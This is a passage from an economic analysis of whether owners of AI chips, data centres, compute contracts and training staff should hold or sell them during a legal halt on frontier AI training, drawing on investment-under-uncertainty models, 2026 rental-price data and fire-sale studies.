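News other than silence makes the decision harder. Suppose λ is either 2 or 0.2, with a 20% chance of the higher rate, and a vote in three months will reveal which. The average is 0.56, below the threshold of 0.62, so an owner who expected no vote should sell. But waiting for the vote is worth 51.6, while selling now brings 50. The owner pays three months of holding costs for the chance to learn that the halt will be short, and sells after the vote if the news is bad. When good news is possible, an owner who passes the rule's test should still hold, and one who just fails it may have reason to wait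 for a scheduled event.

*Green Investment under Policy Uncertainty and Bayesian Learning* (Hagspiel, Dalby and colleagues, 2018) studies a version of this problem in which an investor is considering a renewable energy project that depends on a fixed subsidy. The government will cut the subsidy at a random date. The investor doesn't know whether the cut will tend to come early or late, revises its belief as noisy signals arrive, and invests once it is confident enough that the subsidy will last. Signals change its belief fastest when it thinks the two cases are equally likely, and hardly at all when it is nearly sure. An owner who begins a halt convinced that it will be short would therefore learn slowly from speeches and committee hearings, and might hold for too long.

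Better information doesn't always bring a quicker decision. Kwon and Lippman (2010), in *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating*, modelled a firm that runs a small pilot project and watches its noisy profits. The firm expands if its belief that the project is profitable rises above one threshold, and leaves for good if it falls below another. Faster news can shorten or lengthen the time to that decision. A plausible reason is that faster news gets the firm to a given level of confidence sooner, but also makes it worth waiting to become more confident. So if a government published regular progress reports during a halt, owners would not necessarily decide sooner, although their decisions would be better informed.

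That information may be worth a lot. *Green investment and asset stranding under transition scenario uncertainty* (2023) values a coal-fired power plant whose owner has to infer the government's climate policy from carbon emissions. The plant is worth 25% less than it would be if the owner knew the policy. AI owners would also have to rely on indirect signals if Congress did not disclose its plans.

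### Published models of random policy change

The assumption of a constant yearly chance that the law changes comes from an established literature, although most of it deals with investors who fear a change rather than hope for one. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, considered a government that has just introduced a business-friendly reform. Investors think there is a constant chance, π per year, that the reform will collapse. The value of moving capital into the favoured sector is

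(yearly return + π × value after a collapse) / (discount rate + π).

With y − m as the yearly return, λ as π and R as the value after the change, this formula also gives the value of capacity that its owner never sells and that never ages. That value is 80.4 in the worked case with a λ of 1. Chip obsolescence of 30% a year lowers it by nearly a quarter, to about 61.5. Rodrik did not need an ageing term because he was comparing sectors of an economy and assumed that the return stayed constant until the policy changed.

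Rodrik's main result is that the fear of reversal works like a tax. When a collapse would be bad enough to make investors move their capital back, the tax equals π, the yearly chance of collapse, times the combined cost of entering and leaving. If that cost is three-quarters of the capital, a 10% chance of collapse requires a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points, and a 20% chance requires 15. Rodrik noted that 7.5 points was two to three times a reasonable real interest rate.

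When the AI halt ends, restarting carries the same hidden tax if owners think Congress could impose a second halt. Suppose hiring a team back, rebuilding a training run and later winding it all down again would cost 20, and the chance of another halt is 25% a year. The threat costs the owner an expected 5 a year, equal to half the upkeep of the idle cluster. An owner should subtract that amount from R before applying the rule. A temporary or contested repeal would justify a much larger deduction than a settled one.

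Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, studied a case closer to the halt, a single tax change of uncertain size. In her main model, firms know the date of the change. They stop investing for a time beforehand, store up projects and cash, and invest in a burst once they learn the new rate. In her numerical example, the tax rate will rise in six months from 20% to either 22% or 42%, with roughly equal probability, and the firm invests nothing until then. When the date is also random, with a constant arrival rate, firms build up cash and projects only if that rate is high enough. If the change is unlikely to come soon, they carry on almost as usual. Similarly, under the holding rule, waiting is worthwhile only if λ is above a minimum.

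The firms in Stokey's model can wait because nobody else can take their projects. A halted owner similarly keeps its cluster however long it waits. It has less control over whether it can still sell, because a buyer who needs chips this year may have bought them elsewhere by next year.

In some models, policy uncertainty makes firms act sooner. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) compares a tax policy that drifts continuously with one that changes in occasional random jumps. Under jumps, expecting a switch reduces the gain from delaying, and firms may invest earlier as uncertainty rises. Hagspiel and colleagues describe a related finding by Boomsma and Linnerud that the risk of a government withdrawing an energy subsidy slows investment if the cut applies to existing plants, but speeds it up if existing plants keep their terms.

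An investor has a reason to hurry when acting now secures today's terms, for example by locking in a subsidy. Selling during a halt does the same, because the seller keeps the money however the law changes. The more an owner fears a permanent ban that would reduce the resale price, the sooner it should sell, which is the effect of μ in the extended rule. If the main uncertainty is when the halt will end, and the price would hold up in the meantime, the owner has no such reason to hurry.

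Governments have also changed the terms for existing owners in renewable energy. Hagspiel and colleagues cite an estimate that Spain's revision of its subsidies cut the expected income of many projects by 40%, which left investors unable to meet their debt payments. One of the lawsuits that followed ended in a ruling that the investors could easily have foreseen a revision. An owner promised that its existing cluster would keep its old rights after a halt should therefore use a lower R than the promise implies.

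### Where the assumptions could fail

The rule is risk-neutral, so a gamble is worth its average payoff. A diversified shareholder might accept that for one cluster, but the end of an AI halt would probably raise technology shares generally. The cluster would then pay off when investors were already richer and valued extra money less. If they valued a dollar received when the halt ended at 80 cents, the owner should multiply λ by 0.8 and hold only if the halt's expected duration was under about 15 months. Rodrik's investors are also risk-neutral, and he noted that risk aversion would make his results less favorable to investment.

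Accounting for managers who personally dislike uncertain dates would require a different model of preferences, and economists have not settled on one. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, find that two widely used models that separate attitudes to time from attitudes to risk violate a basic principle of impatience at all the commonly used settings. The principle is that a person facing a gamble over two prizes and two dates should want the larger prize paired with the earlier date.

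The rule assumes that owners cannot influence λ, the rate at which the halt ends. Rodrik dropped the equivalent assumption about reforms in the second half of his paper. Investors who respond to a reform then lobby to keep it, so investment makes the reform less likely to collapse, and a shared expectation of failure can cause it to fail. A halt could produce a similar loop, because owners with idle clusters have a strong reason to press for its end. If many of them sold to businesses that need only inference, the lobby would weaken, λ would fall, and the remaining owners would have more reason to sell. Sales could instead raise λ, because a large stock of idle chips might alarm legislators and make them reluctant to end the halt.

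The rule considers one owner in isolation and takes R as given, but a cluster is worth more when training resumes if few others are ready to train. So an owner would need to estimate how many of its competitors were also holding, and those competitors would face the same problem.

The rule takes the resale price as given and assumes it falls only because the chips age. If other owners were selling at the same time, the price would fall faster. An extra 10% decline a year would raise the minimum λ from 0.62 to 0.72 and cut the longest acceptable expected duration to about 17 months. Buyers can count quiet months too, so the price might already have dropped by the time an owner reached month 20.

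The rule treats a sale as irreversible, which overstates the case for holding if the owner could buy similar capacity when the halt ended. If the owner could buy it for 80, selling early would lose only the difference between 80 and the sale price. The rule should then use 80 instead of 100 for R, and the owner would hold only if the expected duration was under about 12 months. The argument for keeping R at 100 is that nothing might be for sale at 80 if every developer wanted chips in the same month and manufacturers had long order books.

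Selling part of the cluster can also be better than selling all of it. Suppose half the cluster would be worth 70 to its owner after the halt and the second half would add only 30, with resale value and upkeep split equally between them. Applying the rule to each half, the owner should sell the second half unless it expects the halt to end within about four months, but should keep the first half if it expects the halt to last less than about 35 months. This pattern suits a firm with many separate research projects. A frontier training run is closer to the opposite case, because half a cluster may be too small to train a competitive model. If so, an owner who sold half would lose most of R, and the choice is between keeping the whole cluster and selling all of it.

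## What AI capacity costs to hold and can earn during a halt

The holding rule depends on what capacity earns during the halt (y), what it costs to keep (m), how fast it loses value (δ) and what it would sell for (S). There is better evidence on all four than on when a halt will end. The numbers differ widely between chips, buildings, power connections, contracts and staff. Current numbers support holding chips, because a halt on training alone would leave customers free to rent them.

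### How much computing goes to training

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, it gave the most detailed accounts of any AI laboratory. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that spending, free use for up to 7%, and training, research and internal use for at least 66%. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44%.

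OpenAI's split was more even. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly equally between inference and R&D in 2025, after giving more to R&D in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024.

Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished model, used a small share of R&D computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments used most of the rest. A halt on runs above 10²⁵ operations would stop the final runs but leave many experiments legal, so a laboratory could keep using some of its research chips. The experiments would be worth less, though, if no large run could follow them.

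All these splits are estimated from spending. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), such estimates can't track in detail how companies use their chips, though the companies probably track this closely.

It is less clear how many training chips could move to serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic's filing describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure might suit it poorly if its needs changed. Gan therefore models both extremes, one in which freed chips serve customers at once and one in which they can't. We think the first is closer to the truth for chips, because the same chip can train and run a model, though the second may be closer for buildings and long contracts.

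Customers would probably take much of the computing freed by a halt at first. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its capacity, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI computing, so chips have many other users. If R&D takes half to two-thirds of the laboratories' share, a worldwide halt would free at most about a third of all AI chips.

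### What chips rent for

Chip rents are usually quoted per chip per hour. In the table below, the H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to its Blackwell generation. Digital Citizen reports the January and August figures, which come from Silicon Data, a company that sells price indices. Akash Network (2026) published the median advertised prices, which cover 69 providers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the November prices but does not name its index.

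| Chip | Silicon Data, January | Silicon Data, August | Advertised median, August | Implied price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | just under 2 | approaching 3 | 3.38 | 2.95 |
| H200 | – | – | 4.47 | 6.88 |
| B200 | just under 5 | 5.50–5.80 | 6.22 | 9.52 |
| B300 | – | – | 7.98 | 10.85 |

*Dollars per chip per hour, 2026.*

Advertised prices tend to be higher than what renters pay. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures cover different providers and days, so the 29% gap is only a rough guide. The largest clouds list much higher prices. Laurent (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, lists an eight-H100 machine at $55.04 an hour at Amazon ($6.88 a chip) and $88.49 at Google. An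 owner estimating y should start from the transaction price and allow for hours when nobody rents the chip.

Indices can also differ by a factor of two. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that Ornn's index had the B200 at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. The March figure is less than half of Silicon Data's January figure.

Rents rose during 2026, but accounts differ on how much. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, put the rise since January at 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111% and 54%. Its figures may combine two different measures, because Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the largest gap between actual rents and a steady six-year decline. According to the Russian report, H100 and B200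 rents fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering, so an owner who sold because they expected the fall to continue would have missed the recovery.

Many of the firms behind these figures benefit when people believe that chips keep their value. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Akash runs a marketplace for computing and used the August medians as the base for a forecast that rents on newer chips would rise 10% to 20% in 2027. Silicon Data (2025) markets its indices for modelling depreciation and for loans secured on chips. Ornn has more to gain from trading volume than from high prices, because it and the exchange operator ICE plan futures contracts based on its index, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.

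Platts, a price-reporting service owned by S&P Global, has less obvious reason to favour either direction. S&P Global Energy announced daily Platts assessments of US rents for the same four chips, with separate prices for rentals that the provider can interrupt. The prices go to subscribers, so they can't yet settle the public disagreement.

### What a chip is worth if it only serves customers

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and finds a renter three-quarters of the time. It earns about $18,000 a year. If that income shrinks by 30% a year and investors require 12%, all the future income is worth

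y/(r + δ) = 18,000/0.42 ≈ $42,900 today.

The formula leaves out the holding cost, m. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts. If space, power and cooling cost $200 a month per kilowatt, and maintenance and insurance add $1,000 a year per chip, then m is about $4,000 a year per chip. The table below deducts m and assumes that the owner scraps the chip once the rent no longer covers it.

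| Rent per hour | Obsolescence rate | Value ignoring holding cost | Value after holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | 30% | 42,900 | 22,600 |
| $2.74 | 15% | 66,700 | 38,900 |
| $2.74 | 50% | 29,000 | 14,400 |
| $1.37 | 30% | 21,400 | 5,300 |

*Dollars per H100. Illustrative calculation.*

Halving the rent cuts the value after holding cost by about three-quarters, because space and power still cost the same. The simple formula is therefore reliable only when rents are high.

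A buyer who plans to rent the chip out should be willing to pay up to the value in the last column, so that value sets a floor under S. The floor falls if rents fall, which could happen quickly if many owners sold or rented out training chips at once.

The owner can also rent the chip to customers while waiting for the halt to end. If the owner can earn as much from it as a buyer could, the income covers the upkeep, the fall in price and the return that the sale money would have earned. Those terms cancel, and the holding rule becomes λ(R − S) > 0. The owner should then hold however long the halt may last, if the chip would be worth more to the owner once training resumed.

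The worked case assumed that the $100 million cluster earned nothing during the halt. At about $35,600 a chip, the midpoint of the range that IntuitionLabs (2026) cites for new eight-chip servers, $100 million buys about 2,800 H100s. At October's transaction price for rentals, they would earn roughly $50 million a year. The owner needed only $31 million a year to justify holding the cluster, even if the halt were certain never to end. If the resale value stayed at $50 million, the halt's ending rate would matter to the owner's decision only if rents fell below about $1.70 an hour. That is possible, since the H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January.

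Switching off a chip saves only its electricity, about $900 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the owner still pays for the space. Running the chip is better at any rent above roughly 10 cents an hour, so it would stand idle only if the law forbade its use or the owner could find no customer.

A laboratory that serves its own models might earn more than the rental price. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve paying customers. OpenAI's margin before other costs was thinner in late 2025, when Epoch AI (2026) estimates that it took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference computing. Neither ratio would apply to a laboratory's whole training fleet, because the best-paying customers already have their computing and a laboratory that tripled its supply would have to cut prices to find more.

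### How fast chips lose value

H100 rents were around $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex. By January 2026 they were just under $2, a fall of about half each year, or a δ of about 70%. The recovery to $2.95 brings the average since early 2024 down to about 36% a year, close to the 30% in the worked case. These figures come from different indices, but the larger problem is that the estimate depends heavily on when the owner makes it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that until late 2025 most of the industry expected Hopper rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. Within months, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026.

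The public dispute is about how companies account for the cost of chips. A company spreads a chip's cost over the years it expects to use it, so assuming a longer life lowers the expense each year and raises reported profit. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, says the large technology firms assume lives of five or six years for equipment with an economic life of two or three. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

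Meta and Amazon have changed their assumed equipment lives in opposite directions. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's (2026) *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Amazon shortened its figure from six years to five, which added $889 million of expense in nine months, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*.

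Rising rents for older chips have hurt Michael Burry's argument that AI chips would lose value fast, according to Duprey (2026) in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Burry replies that old chips are earning more because memory and power are scarce, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He also objects to a chart Nvidia showed investors, saying that people have mistaken its Silicon Data figures for resale prices when they are projected rental income over an assumed eight-year life.

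Burry cites the computer-leasing firms of the 1960s as a historical comparison. They wrote off IBM machines over eight years, while IBM used four. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed after IBM launched its next generation, and by 1970 the leasing firms' shares had fallen by roughly 80%.

Both sides have money at stake, since Burry holds options that pay if Nvidia's shares fall and Meta reports higher profits when it assumes longer lives for its chips. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) argues that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays. We agree, but for an owner in a halt the accounting matters less than the reason rents are high. If Burry is right that the reason is scarcity, a halt on training would ease the shortage and bring rents down, while a ban on construction would prolong the shortage.

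The depreciation schedule could still affect managers' decisions. Two years after purchase, a six-year schedule leaves 67% of the cost on the books and a three-year schedule leaves 33%. Selling at half the original price would therefore show a loss under the six-year schedule and a gain under the three-year one, although the seller receives the same amount of money. Managers who dislike reporting losses would hold capacity longer under the six-year schedule.

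CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a vendor's guide that uses data-centre operators' figures, assumes that an H100 server keeps 20% of its price after four years and that H200 and B200 servers keep 30%. Those assumptions imply a δ of about 40% for the H100 and 30% for the other two.

Actual second-hand prices are hard to find. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists new 40-gigabyte A100 cards, from the generation before Hopper, at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800. A Reddit user reported used cards selling for $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent cautions that these are asking prices and do not establish a market-wide discount.

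Chinese prices allow a check on the formula. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting firm, recorded an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan when the highest monthly rent was 85,000 yuan (SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*). A year at that rent was 30% of the price. If r + δ is 30% and r is 12%, buyers expect the chip to lose about 18% of its value a year, or less once the holding cost is deducted. SMM warns that one quote can't represent the market.

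Long leases imply an even slower decline in rents. In October, SMM reported that H200 servers for near-immediate delivery were leasing at 127,000 yuan a month. An early-September quote for a five-year contract was 111,000 yuan a month. At a 12% discount rate, the two would be worth the same over five years if rents fell by about 6% a year. But the quotes are weeks apart, and American export controls make these chips unusually scarce in China, so we would not apply the 6% figure elsewhere.

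### Buildings and power connections

A data-centre building can house chips for any purpose, but its location may tie it more closely to training. Customers who want quick answers need chips nearby, and some large training sites are remote because power was available there. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that renters for inference pay a premium for chips they can use immediately.

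The building wears out slowly, but its design can quickly become outdated. Burry points out that data centres take three to five years to build and leases run for 13 to 20 years, while the power density and cooling needs of AI chips can change within 12 to 18 months (Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities*). SMM gives an example from China, where cabinets are moving from 7 or 10 kilowatts with air cooling to 20 kilowatts with liquid cooling. A hall that suits today's chips might need an expensive refit after a three-year halt, and the owner should deduct that cost from R.

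A tenant also pays rent on an empty building. If the rent is above market, the tenant might have to pay someone to take over the lease, which makes S negative. Under the holding rule, a negative S favours holding, because the tenant would pay to give up the building and pay again to find another when the halt ends.

A power connection is not tied to training and does not become obsolete. It may even gain value during a halt. S&P Global's 451 Research estimates that expected chip shipments will require more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030. The connection stays with its site, so the owner generally has to sell or keep the two together.

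An owner who idles capacity still pays the minimum charge in its utility contract and cannot recover what it has spent on grid upgrades. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). An owner who gave up a grid connection might wait years for another. The terms might also be different, because in June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users. We think most owners would sell their chips before they gave up their grid connections.

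### Contracts that outlast the halt

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so much of their capacity consists of contracts. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the deals named in Anthropic's filing at between $782 billion and $807 billion. The exit terms vary widely.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | only on default |
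| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | limited cases, such as late delivery |

*Selected deals, from Tom's Hardware.*

The total mixes minimum payments with upper limits. Reuters, using an earlier confidential prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK. On either figure, most of the money is due even if Anthropic trains nothing. None of the exits Tom's Hardware lists covers a legal halt. A supplier might be excused if the law barred it from delivering, but a ban on training would not stop Google or Amazon from delivering chips.

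A payment that the firm owes whether or not it keeps the capacity should not affect its decision to hold. A payment belongs in m only if giving up the capacity would end it. A laboratory with a non-cancellable contract should therefore use the chips for anything that earns more than the extra cost of running them, or sublet them if the contract allows.

Anthropic can choose whether to keep the SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic could not resell it, so S is zero, and the rule is to keep the contract if λR + y > m. Here R is how much better off Anthropic would be with the contract on the day training resumed than if it had to find new capacity. If inference earned back 60% of the cost, keeping the contract would lose about $15 billion a year. To justify that loss, R would have to exceed about $15 billion if λ is 1, or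 about $7.5 billion if λ is 2. Anthropic would have to give three months' notice to end the contract, and would pay about $9 billion during that time.

Leasing can shift the risk of obsolescence to the lessor. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that stays off Anthropic's balance sheet. If the laboratory can return the chips when a lease ends, the lessor bears any extra loss of value during a halt, while the laboratory keeps paying rent.

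Fixed payments also limit how long a laboratory can hold its capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The payments build up over several years, so a halt in 2027 would be much easier to survive than one in 2029, unless revenue had grown to match.

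The large technology firms have similar commitments. Nine of them, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, have disclosed agreements to buy $1.9 trillion of chips, energy and data-centre infrastructure and to pay $1.2 trillion under leases that begin later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’* (2026). Many of these agreements are apparently difficult to cancel.

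### Keeping the staff

Specialists in large training runs are probably the asset most specific to frontier training. A firm can't sell them, and they can leave at any time. Their skills may fade if nobody is allowed to practise at full scale, and competitors abroad or in other industries will offer them jobs.

Staff cost much less than computing. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026), using Epoch AI's data, shows that computing took most of the spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Even at an assumed $1 million each, they would cost $5.3 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's annual computing bill at its first-half rate of spending.

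Paying specialists during a halt buys an option to restart quickly. Suppose a team of 200 costs $200 million a year and does other work worth $120 million, such as safety research or improving smaller models. Keeping the team then costs a net $80 million a year. With a λ of 1, the firm should keep the team if having it when training resumes would save more than $80 million in recruitment and lost time. If the halt is expected to last four years, the saving would have to exceed $320 million. A few months' delay could easily cost a business earning billions that much, so we expect laboratories to keep their core training teams through quite long halts.

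Resignations don't change this threshold much at first, because payroll shrinks along with the team. But once too few people remain to manage a large run, the option loses most of its value at once.

A bonus paid only when training resumes would cost the firm nothing if the halt became permanent. But employees would not know when they would be paid, and DeJarnette and colleagues found that people tend to dislike that kind of uncertainty. The firm might have to offer a larger bonus than a simple calculation would give, or pay part of it on fixed dates.

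### How the terms of the halt change the numbers

A halt on training alone leaves inference legal, so y stays large and the floor under S remains. The superintelligence bill would reduce y further, because its bans on modifying covered models and deploying unreleased ones would stop existing services from improving. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Under the bill, a similar gain that required a new covered model would have to wait until the halt ended. A laboratory that had just finished training a model could not sell it, and would have to earn y from older models or by renting out its chips.

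The bill would also affect firms that rent out chips, since some of their customers train or adapt models. The effect might be modest because much of that work is small. SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* describes a company in China that wanted 128 H200 chips to train and fine-tune a model. Running at full speed for a year, those chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the bill's threshold. An American customer could still do this work under the bill, but could not use the chips to fine-tune a covered model.

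A ban on construction, such as S. 4214, would raise y for data centres already running, because demand would grow while domestic supply could not. It would probably also lower δ, because older chips would face less competition if nobody could install newer ones. In the earlier table, cutting δ from 30% to 15% raises the value of an H100 from $22,600 to $38,900 with rent unchanged.

Uninstalled chips would fare much worse, because they would earn nothing during a halt and purchase contracts might keep delivering more of them. Burry counts more than $400 billion of unfinished construction at five large technology companies, and says some Nvidia chips may be losing value in warehouses. The limits in S. 4214 on building, upgrades and exports would keep the chips' resale price low, so under the holding rule an owner would keep them even through a long halt. With an S of 10, an R of 40 and negligible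 storage costs, an owner should hold if the halt's expected duration is under about seven years.

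## Resale prices and debt when many owners sell at once

The holding rule takes the resale value, S, as given, but in an industry-wide halt many owners might sell at once and lower S. How far S fell would depend on who was left to buy, and owners with loans would have the least control over when they sold.

### Why the usual buyers would be missing

Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, gave the standard explanation of such falls. A firm in trouble would normally get the best price for a specialised asset from a competitor, which knows how to use it. But competitors are often in trouble and short of money at the same time, so the asset sells for less than it is worth in its best use. Shleifer and Vishny count this as a cost of borrowing even in good years, because debt may one day force a firm to sell when prices are low.

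That cost also depends on how much other owners have borrowed. *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value, and Endogenous Capital Structure Heterogeneity* (2021) points out that if a firm's peers carry more debt, a downturn brings more sellers and leaves fewer firms able to buy, which deepens the discount for every seller.

A halt on training closely fits Shleifer and Vishny's argument, with one difference. In their account, competitors could use the asset but can't pay for it. During a halt, a rival laboratory might have plenty of money but no legal use for a training cluster, except as a bet on when the halt will end.

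### What closed factories and used aircraft sold for

The aerospace industry went through something similar after the Cold War. American defence purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied the sale of more than 20,000 lots of equipment from three southern Californian plants that large aerospace companies closed or scaled back in the 1990s. The machines were for sale because demand had collapsed, so there is little reason to think they were unusually bad.

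Ramey and Shapiro knew the original price of 127 pieces of equipment from one plant. After adjusting for inflation and age, they estimate that the plant received 28 cents for each dollar of replacement cost. The discount was larger for more specialised machines, at 42% for forklifts, 63% for ordinary machine tools and 84% for gantry profilers, which carry large sections of wing or fuselage to the cutting head.

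The fast links that let thousands of AI chips train one model could lose their value, because a customer who runs a small model on a few chips has no use for them. Something similar happened to a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles an hour. The company that bought it rents it to designers of bicycle helmets and to architects, most of whom need only low speeds, so the top speed, which was expensive to build, is worth nothing to them.

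Aerospace buyers still paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment. They bought 24% of the three plants' equipment by value, although aerospace firms made less than 1% of American equipment purchases in 1993. The seller's finances also mattered. The first plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months finding buyers privately before holding an auction, while the second plant's owner was heavily indebted and went straight to auction. Aerospace buyers took 32% of the first plant's equipment and under 5% of the second's, although the two plants seem to have had similar machines.

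Items in the private sale sold for about 55% more than items at auction. Much of that gap reflects who came to the private sale. When Ramey and Shapiro control for the buyer's industry, the premium falls to 25% and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The price estimates also come from a single plant, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

Aircraft are much easier to resell. Todd Pulvino tested the fire-sale argument in 1998 on 467 sales of used commercial aircraft. *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?*, a summary of his study by the investment firm AQR, reports that banks and leasing companies paid 30% below the average market price during industry slumps, about twice the discount that other airlines got. There was no discount when the industry was growing. Airlines with above-average debt and little cash received lower prices than their rivals.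 At Ramey and Shapiro's request, Pulvino also fitted their model to 391 sales, mostly from years of growth, and found a discount of 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

A later study, *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts* (Franks, Seth and colleagues, 2021), found that distressed airlines neglect maintenance and that the poorer condition of their aircraft explains half of the discount. It found no sign that the aircraft went to less productive users. An owner of AI capacity who saves on upkeep during a halt should therefore expect a lower resale price to offset some of the saving.

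The resale market for AI chips is probably more like the market for aircraft than the one for gantry profilers, because thousands of firms can use a standard chip for inference. If so, the aircraft evidence implies that the state of the inference market when the halt begins would determine the resale discount. The discount could be small if demand for inference is growing quickly, but otherwise even a standard chip would sell badly.

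### If half of all AI chips moved to inference

Suppose half of all AI chips are used for training and half for inference, and a worldwide halt moves the training chips to inference. Inference supply doubles. How far the rental price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. Nobody has measured it for a change of this size. With an elasticity of −2, demand doubles when the price is multiplied by 2^(−1/2), or about 0.71. The rental price of each chip would then fall by about 29%, although customers would spend 41% more on inference in total.

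The chip's resale value would fall by a larger percentage than its rent because the upkeep stays the same. The rental price of an H100 would drop 29%, from $2.74 an hour in October to $1.94. On the earlier assumptions, the chip's value to a buyer who planned to rent it out would fall 47%, from $22,600 to about $12,000.

The table applies this to the worked case, the $100 million training cluster that earns nothing during the halt, assuming that the cluster's resale value falls in proportion to the value of a chip and that its resumption value, R, stays at 100. It also includes the case where only a third of all chips move, roughly the most that the laboratories' research share would free.

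| Chips that move to inference | Elasticity | Rent per hour | Value of an H100 | Cluster's resale value | Holds if expected duration is under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $2.74 | $22,600 | 50 | 19 months |
| A third | −2 | $2.24 | $15,800 | 35 | 32 months |
| A third | −1 | $1.83 | $10,600 | 23 | 46 months |
| Half | −2 | $1.94 | $12,000 | 26 | 42 months |
| Half | −1 | $1.37 | $5,300 | 12 | 71 months |

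*Illustrative calculation. Cluster values in millions of dollars.*

If customers were much less responsive to price, with an elasticity of −0.5, moving half the chips would cut the rent by three-quarters and make an H100 worth almost nothing to anyone planning to rent it out.

If customers wanted 50% more computing each year at any given price, demand would absorb the extra chips and end the slump in about 20 months, provided that no new chips arrived. If the halt banned only training, manufacturers would keep delivering new chips and the recovery would take longer. Some training clusters would take time to switch to other work, because their owners would need to sign up customers and perhaps change how they connect the chips, so prices could fall over several months.

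### Selling before the fall and holding after it

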